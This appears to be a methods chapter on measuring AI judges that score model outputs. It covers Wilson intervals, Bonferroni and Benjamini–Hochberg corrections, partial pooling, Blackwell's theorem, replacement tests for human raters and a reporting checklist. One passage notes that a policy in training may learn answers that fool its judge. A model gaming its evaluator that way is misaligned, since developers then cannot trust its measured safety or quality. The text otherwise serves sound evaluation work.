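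### What small groups cost

A judge that is right on 36 of 40 items has an accuracy of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 96%. This is the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual formula for small groups and for rates near 0% or 100%. For an observed rate $\hat p$ among $n$ items, with $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

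| Items in the group | 95% interval for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 40 | 77% to 96% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 400 | 87% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

Estimating an overall accuracy of 90% to within about five points takes roughly 140 labeled items. The same precision for each of ten groups therefore takes about 1,400. Estimating the difference in accuracy between two groups with the same margin takes about 280 items in each.

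Recall is computed only from the positive items, so if 10% of the answers in a group of 40 are harmful, it depends on four answers. A judge that catches all four has an observed recall of 100%, with an interval that starts at 51%. Collecting extra harmful answers for the small groups is usually better than labeling more answers at random, but the developer then has to weight the groups by their real shares when computing the overall figure.

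Repeated judgments of the same item add less information than judgments of new items. The 154 judgments on precise instructions in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* come from 77 tasks, each judged in both orders. The margin of error around the 38% result is about 8 percentage points if the two judgments of each task are independent, and 11 if the second always repeats the first.

#### Testing many groups at once

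If a judge is equally good in 20 groups and a developer runs an independent test on each at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one group looks different by accident is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the developer would test each group at 0.25%.

For example, comparing the two judges from RewardBench 2 across six domains requires each difference to be significant at 0.05 / 6, or 0.83%. The approximate p-values below treat the two judges' results as independent. Since both judges saw the same prompts, a paired test on individual items would usually be more sensitive.

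| Domain | Difference | p-value | Significant after Bonferroni? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 8.7 points | under 0.001 | Yes |
| Factuality | 12.8 points | under 0.001 | Yes |
| Precise instruction following | 18.1 points | 0.001 | Yes |
| Safety | 4.9 points | 0.003 | Yes |
| Math | 11.2 points | 0.012 | No |
| Ties | 0.2 points | 0.97 | No |

The 5-point difference in safety passes the test even though the 11-point difference in math does not. Safety has more than twice as many prompts as math, and both judges' safety scores are close to 100%, where results vary less.

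Bonferroni suits a claim that must not be wrong, but it misses many real differences when there are many groups. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. A developer sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most $0.05 \times k/m$, where $k$ is its position, and accepts that difference and all those before it. Math's p-value is fifth of six, so its limit is 4.2%, and it passes. The method keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones at 5% or less, which is reasonable for choosing groups to examine further.

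#### Partial pooling

A developer with many small groups faces a choice between noisy separate figures and one figure that treats all groups alike. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each group's figure towards the mean, and moves small groups further:

$$\hat p_g^{\text{pooled}} = \bar p + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_g^2}\,(\hat p_g - \bar p)$$

Here $\hat p_g$ is the observed accuracy of group $g$, $s_g$ is its standard error, $\bar p$ is the mean over all groups, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies between groups. The estimate of $\tau^2$ is the variance of the observed accuracies minus the average $s_g^2$. If this is zero or negative, the data give no sign that the groups' true accuracies differ.

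Suppose mean accuracy is 90% and the groups' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. A group of 40 items with an observed accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 4.7 points (calculated from the 90% mean because the group's own figure is noisy). The fraction in the formula is 0.42, so the pooled estimate is 84%. With 400 items, the fraction would be 0.88 and the estimate 77%.

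Pooled figures are more accurate on average, and they make a developer less likely to react to an unlucky sample. But they can hide a group that really is unusual, because the formula assumes that all groups come from the same distribution. If a judge is good at 19 ordinary topics and bad at one dangerous one, pooling makes the judge look better on the dangerous topic than it is. For a group where errors would do serious harm, a developer should look at the unpooled figure and its interval, and collect more labels if the interval is too wide to decide.

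## When one number is enough, and how to report more than one

Breaking results down by use, criterion and topic requires more labels and gives readers a long list of numbers. A single agreement score avoids both problems, and critics usually underestimate the arguments for it.

### The case for a single score

The developer of a judge often doesn't know how others will use it. Guerdan and colleagues start from this situation, where one team selects a judge and others use it for content moderation, benchmark scoring or automated attacks on a model. They compare it to choosing a classifier by log-likelihood, which rewards high probabilities for the correct labels, when someone will later apply it at one particular threshold.

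Percent agreement has a real justification here. Let a false alarm cost $c$ and a miss $1-c$, and suppose every value of $c$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Both errors then cost ½ on average, so the yes/no judge with the fewest errors has the lowest expected cost. If the judge instead gives a probability of harm $p$, and users block an answer when $p > c$, the average costs of a harmful and a harmless answer are

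$$\int_p^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} \qquad\qquad \int_0^p c\,dc = \frac{p^2}{2}$$

Averaged over a test set, this is half the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the judge's probabilities and the true labels (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). A developer who knows nothing about the costs could therefore reasonably report the Brier score for probabilities and percent agreement for plain labels.

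This reasoning covers only decisions about single answers, such as filtering, and most users know something about how serious each kind of error is for them. A developer can serve them better by publishing the judge's output and the reference label for every test item, along with the item's prompt, topic and AI system. Each user can then compute the metric they need without collecting new labels. If the items have to stay private, the counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes are enough to compare yes/no filters.

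A single score also makes it easy to compare many judges, and it needs few labels. For example, the test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) needs only 50 to 100 items to decide whether a judge can replace human raters. But a developer can calculate recall, precision and the false-alarm rate from the same labels as percent agreement. More labels are needed when harmful answers are rare, when the developer wants separate results for small groups, or when the use requires several labeled answers per prompt. A developer with only 100 labels should use them for the metric that matters for the judge's intended use.

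### Do the metrics move together?

Some evidence suggests that a judge that is good by one metric is usually good by the others, in which case it matters little which one a developer reports. Calderon and colleagues compared standard metrics with their own, the probability that a judge's label is at least as close to the other raters' labels as a random person's label is. On tasks with discrete labels, six language models ranked in nearly the same order by accuracy as by this probability, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.92. The benchmark scores of Malik and colleagues and the overall correlations of Landesberg's five judges also predicted well which judges did best at best-of-n selection.

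SummEval, a dataset of summary ratings, is one exception. Of the six models, Mistral 7B had the lowest correlation with human ratings (0.12) but the highest probability of matching or beating a randomly chosen human rater (0.62). For GPT-4o, the two figures were 0.54 and 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an uneven distribution of ratings. When most summaries deserve nearly the same score, a judge can stay close to the human ratings without telling good summaries from bad ones.

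Even when two metrics rank judges alike, one can't replace the other. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) tested 33 judge set-ups on AI responses to workplace tasks. Workers with experience in each occupation had rated the responses from 1 to 9, with 7 meaning just good enough to use without edits. Of the 33 set-ups, 25 ordered at least 60% of the response pairs as the workers did, with half credit for ties. But the judges gave anywhere from 3.0% to 97.9% of responses a score of 7 or higher, while the workers gave 61.1% of them such a score.

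A small average error didn't guarantee a good estimate of the share of acceptable responses either. One set-up with GPT-OSS-120B scored responses only 0.12 points higher than the workers did on average, but overestimated that share by 17 percentage points. Its scores were bunched near the threshold, so a small shift moved many responses across it.

Improving one metric can also make another worse. Lyu and Thompson switched a fine-tuned judge from scoring one response at a time to scoring about five together, with examples in the prompt. Its ordering of responses improved, but its average scores for tasks and occupations agreed less with the workers' averages. They found the same trade-off on new tasks and workers, using criteria they had fixed in advance.

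The workers' ratings aren't a perfect standard. Each response has only one rating, and the workers may have overlooked some errors. Claude Opus 4.7 scored responses 3.2 points lower than the workers on average, and its lower scores may reflect those errors. Either way, its scores would give a wrong estimate of how many responses workers would accept. Rescaling the scores with labeled data removed most of the average bias, but the rescaled scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings.

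### Choosing the flattering metric

A developer who can choose among many metrics can pick one that makes their judge look good. If someone compares two equally good judges on ten independent metrics, each judge has a 99.9% chance of winning on at least one. Real metrics are correlated, so the chance is lower, but it is still high enough that a win on a metric chosen after seeing the results is weak evidence that a judge is better.

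Requiring everyone to report "agreement" wouldn't solve this, because agreement can be calculated in many ways, such as with or without ties. In Lyu and Thompson's test, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with workers on 63.1% of the pairs it ranked, but it ranked only 5.1% of the pairs, so its tie-aware accuracy was 50.7%.

A better safeguard is to choose the metric before seeing the results, based on how the judge will be used. The developer should also write down how the calculation treats ties and missing verdicts. Reporting a standard agreement score next to the chosen metric takes little effort and allows rough comparisons with other work, as long as the test sets are the same.

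A single score is enough when it is the metric for the only use that matters, or when it is used only to discard clearly bad judges. It is also enough for choosing between two judges when one is better for every use and the score ranks that judge higher.

### When one judge is better for every decision

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell showed when one source of information is better than another for every decision. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) states his theorem in a simple form: one source is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when adding noise to the first source's output can reproduce the second's. The noise can depend on the first source's output but not on the truth.

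In the earlier example, judge C flags all 100 harmful answers and 100 of the 900 harmless ones. If a developer tosses a coin for each of C's flags and removes that flag on tails, about 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers stay flagged, which matches B's results. Because anyone with C can reproduce B's performance this way, C is at least as good as B for any decision, even though percent agreement is 90% for both.

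Now add Judge D, which catches 60% of harmful answers and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 100% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.6% | 11.1% | 1% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% | 87% |
| Harmful share of unflagged answers | 5.6% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Total errors | 100 | 100 | 49 |
| Cost if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm | 550 | 100 | 409 |

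D makes half as many errors as C, but its errors do four times as much harm in total if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. D is better when a miss is less than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and C is better above that. Since each judge is better for some decisions, neither is a noisier version of the other.

*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that when the truth has only two possible values, as here, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error. This gives a check for yes/no judges that are better than chance and have labeled the same test set. One judge is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when its precision is at least as high and the harmful share of its unflagged answers is no higher. C and D both pass this check against B. Neither passes it against the other, because D has higher precision and C has a smaller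 harmful share among its unflagged answers.

Any single score must still rank C or D first, or tie them. D scores higher on percent agreement and on kappa (0.68 against 0.62), while C scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.94 against 0.80). All three metrics are valid, but each suits only some users.

Knowing a little about the use can be enough to choose a judge. A developer who is sure that a miss is at least three times as bad as a false alarm can choose C without knowing the exact ratio. Limited knowledge can also help when answers have several levels of quality. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes a comparison limited to decisions where higher quality calls for a higher action, such as a higher grade. This comparison can rank more pairs of sources than Blackwell's, which covers every decision.

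#### What the theorem assumes

Blackwell's theorem concerns the best result that someone could achieve with each source. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states it explicitly for a Bayesian decision maker, who knows how the output relates to the truth and acts on it in the best way. Many developers don't do that. A developer who reads the harm rate directly off the flags gets the correct 10% from B but 20% from C, so B seems better. A developer who corrects for the judges' known error rates gets 10% from both, and the estimate from C is more precise because C's Youden's J is twice as high.

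Training algorithms don't make the best use of a judge either, because they use its scores without adjusting them. Judges X and Y in the section on training carry the same information, but without normalization the policy learns ten times more slowly from Y than from X.

The theorem also assumes that the relation between the judge's output and the truth stays fixed. That relation changes during training, because the policy learns to produce new answers, possibly ones that fool the judge. C could catch every harmful answer at the start of a run and miss most of them by the end. It would then matter little that C was better than B for every decision about the original answers.

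Overall error rates can also hide differences between topics. In this example, C is better than B on every topic, because B is C with flags dropped at random. D is better than B overall but may be worse on some topics. Suppose ten of the harmful answers are about weapons, and D misses all ten while B catches five. If neither falsely flags harmless answers about weapons, B is the better filter for that topic.

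### Can a judge replace a human rater?

Many researchers want to know whether a judge can label data in place of people. Measuring how often the judge agrees with people isn't enough to tell, because people also disagree with each other. A judge that matches the majority label 70% of the time would be a good substitute if a typical person matched it 65% of the time, but a poor one if a typical person matched it 95% of the time.

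Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test compares the judge with each person in turn. It needs at least three people who have labeled the same kind of items:

1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, check whether the judge's label or that person's label is closer to the labels of the others.
3. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
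4. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the lower cost of the judge.
5. Repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. In their experiments with models from 2024, whether a judge passed depended on the dataset and even on the criterion. On images of skin lesions, for example, all the models passed on color-related features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

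A judge can pass without being as good as a person. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, for example, a judge passes if it is closer than each of three experts on 20% of 200 items, further away on 30%, and equally close on the rest.

The basic test can also pass a useless judge when one label is rare. Suppose three experts agree on all 100 answers, ten of which are harmful. Judge A never flags anything, but on 90 answers it agrees with the other experts as closely as each expert does, so $\rho^f$ is 0.9 and $\rho^h$ is 1. The difference is well within the allowance of 0.2, so Judge A passes. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, and anyone who tests a safety judge this way should use it.

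#### A test for people who label different items

The original test requires the same people to label all the items, which crowd workers often don't do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. Their test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's label. It compares $R_h$, the agreement among the human labels, with $R_m$, the agreement after the replacement. Both use Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if

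$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > 0$$

in at least about 95% of the samples. If human agreement is 0.60, for example, the replacement may lower it by up to 0.04. Judge A would fail this test in the example above, because replacing one of three experts with it would lower alpha from 1 to less than 0.5.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). When each judge could use its best prompting method, they passed in 95 (47%). Some of the extra passes are probably luck, because the method was chosen and tested on the same data.

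Omar and colleagues checked the test itself on one dataset, of small photographs with known correct labels. The test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as a typical person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. In simulations, it accepted 88% of the judges that were better than people when given 100 items, and 98% when given 200.

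Both tests depend on the human raters. If the raters and the judge share a mistaken belief, the judge will seem reliable. If the raters hardly agree with one another, there is little for the judge to match. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge that guessed at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Calderon and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately choose weak raters to compare with a judge, so a report should describe the raters and how well they agree.

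Approval to replace a human rater also covers only the job that rater was doing. A judge that passes a test on single labels may still favor one company's systems or be easy to fool when used to train a model.

### A reporting procedure

Several groups have published guidance on reporting results from AI judges. The most detailed is *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a list of 45 questions about the whole evaluation. The questions cover the context of use, the metrics and baselines, whether the report includes unaveraged results, and what harm a wrong result could do. Chehbouni and colleagues hold that an evaluation tool can only be valid for a particular purpose, but their list doesn't specify which metric suits which purpose. Lyu and Thompson propose a six-item standard that begins with the level of the decision, such as single responses or whole occupations.

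A developer can combine this guidance with the metrics for each use in seven steps:

1. Name the decision that depends on the judge, and say which mistakes are worst.
2. Choose test data that resemble the real cases in prevalence, difficulty and the AI systems that wrote the answers.
3. Choose the decision's own metric before looking at the results.
4. Add one diagnostic that helps to explain a bad result.
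5. Report the worst group next to the average.
6. Give an interval for every figure. If several items come from the same prompt or task, resample whole prompts or tasks, because their errors may be related.
7. Compare the judge with a simple baseline and with a human rater, using the same reference labels for all three.

The baseline can change how impressive a result looks. In Lyu and Thompson's test, the best judge with nearly complete results ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. A simple regression that used the words in each response, but not the occupation, reached 64.3%. This shows how much of the workers' ordering can be predicted without understanding the task. It doesn't prove that the judges capture no more than word counts do, because the regression was trained on 36,649 of the workers' ratings and most of the judges were not.

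If a developer uses the test labels to choose a prompt or a threshold, the final figures should come from new labels. It also helps to fill in the plan before running the judge. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that researchers can use reporting checklists while designing a study.

The table lists suitable metrics for each use.

| Use | Main metric | Diagnostic | Common misleading metric |
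|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering answers | Total cost of errors, or recall at a fixed false-alarm rate | Precision at real prevalence | Percent agreement |
| Filtering training data | Precision among the kept examples | Quality of the trained model by an unrelated metric | The filter's own score for the trained model |
| Estimating a rate | Error of the estimated rate | Recall and false-alarm rate for each system | Percent agreement or correlation |
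| Ranking systems | Kendall's tau among systems of similar quality | Bias for or against each system | Kappa on single answers, or correlation across very different systems |
| Best-of-n selection | Recovery | Within-prompt correlation and share of ties | Overall correlation |
| Training reward | Quality of the trained policy according to people | Accuracy and score differences on the policy's own answers | Agreement on a fixed test set |
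| Replacing a human rater | Result of a replacement test | Agreement among the human raters | Accuracy without a human comparison |

For best-of-n selection, Landesberg recommends reporting at least the overall correlation, the within-prompt correlation, recovery and top-1 accuracy. Landesberg also considers overall metrics acceptable for comparing whole models, but Han and Kim's results show that this use needs its own test.

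A report that follows these steps can be short. Suppose a developer wants to use Judge C as a filter and counts each false alarm as 1 point and each miss as 10. On the 1,000 test answers, C's errors total 100 points, compared with 1,000 for no filter and 70 for a human rater who missed 5 harmful answers and raised 20 false alarms. C missed none of the 100 harmful answers (95% interval 0% to 3.7%) and falsely flagged 11.1% of the harmless ones (9.2% to 13.3%). If only 1% of answers in actual use are harmful, about 8% of C's flags will be correct. The developer would also report the results for the worst topic. A reader could then see that C catches nearly all harmful answers but would be a bad choice if a person had to review every flag.
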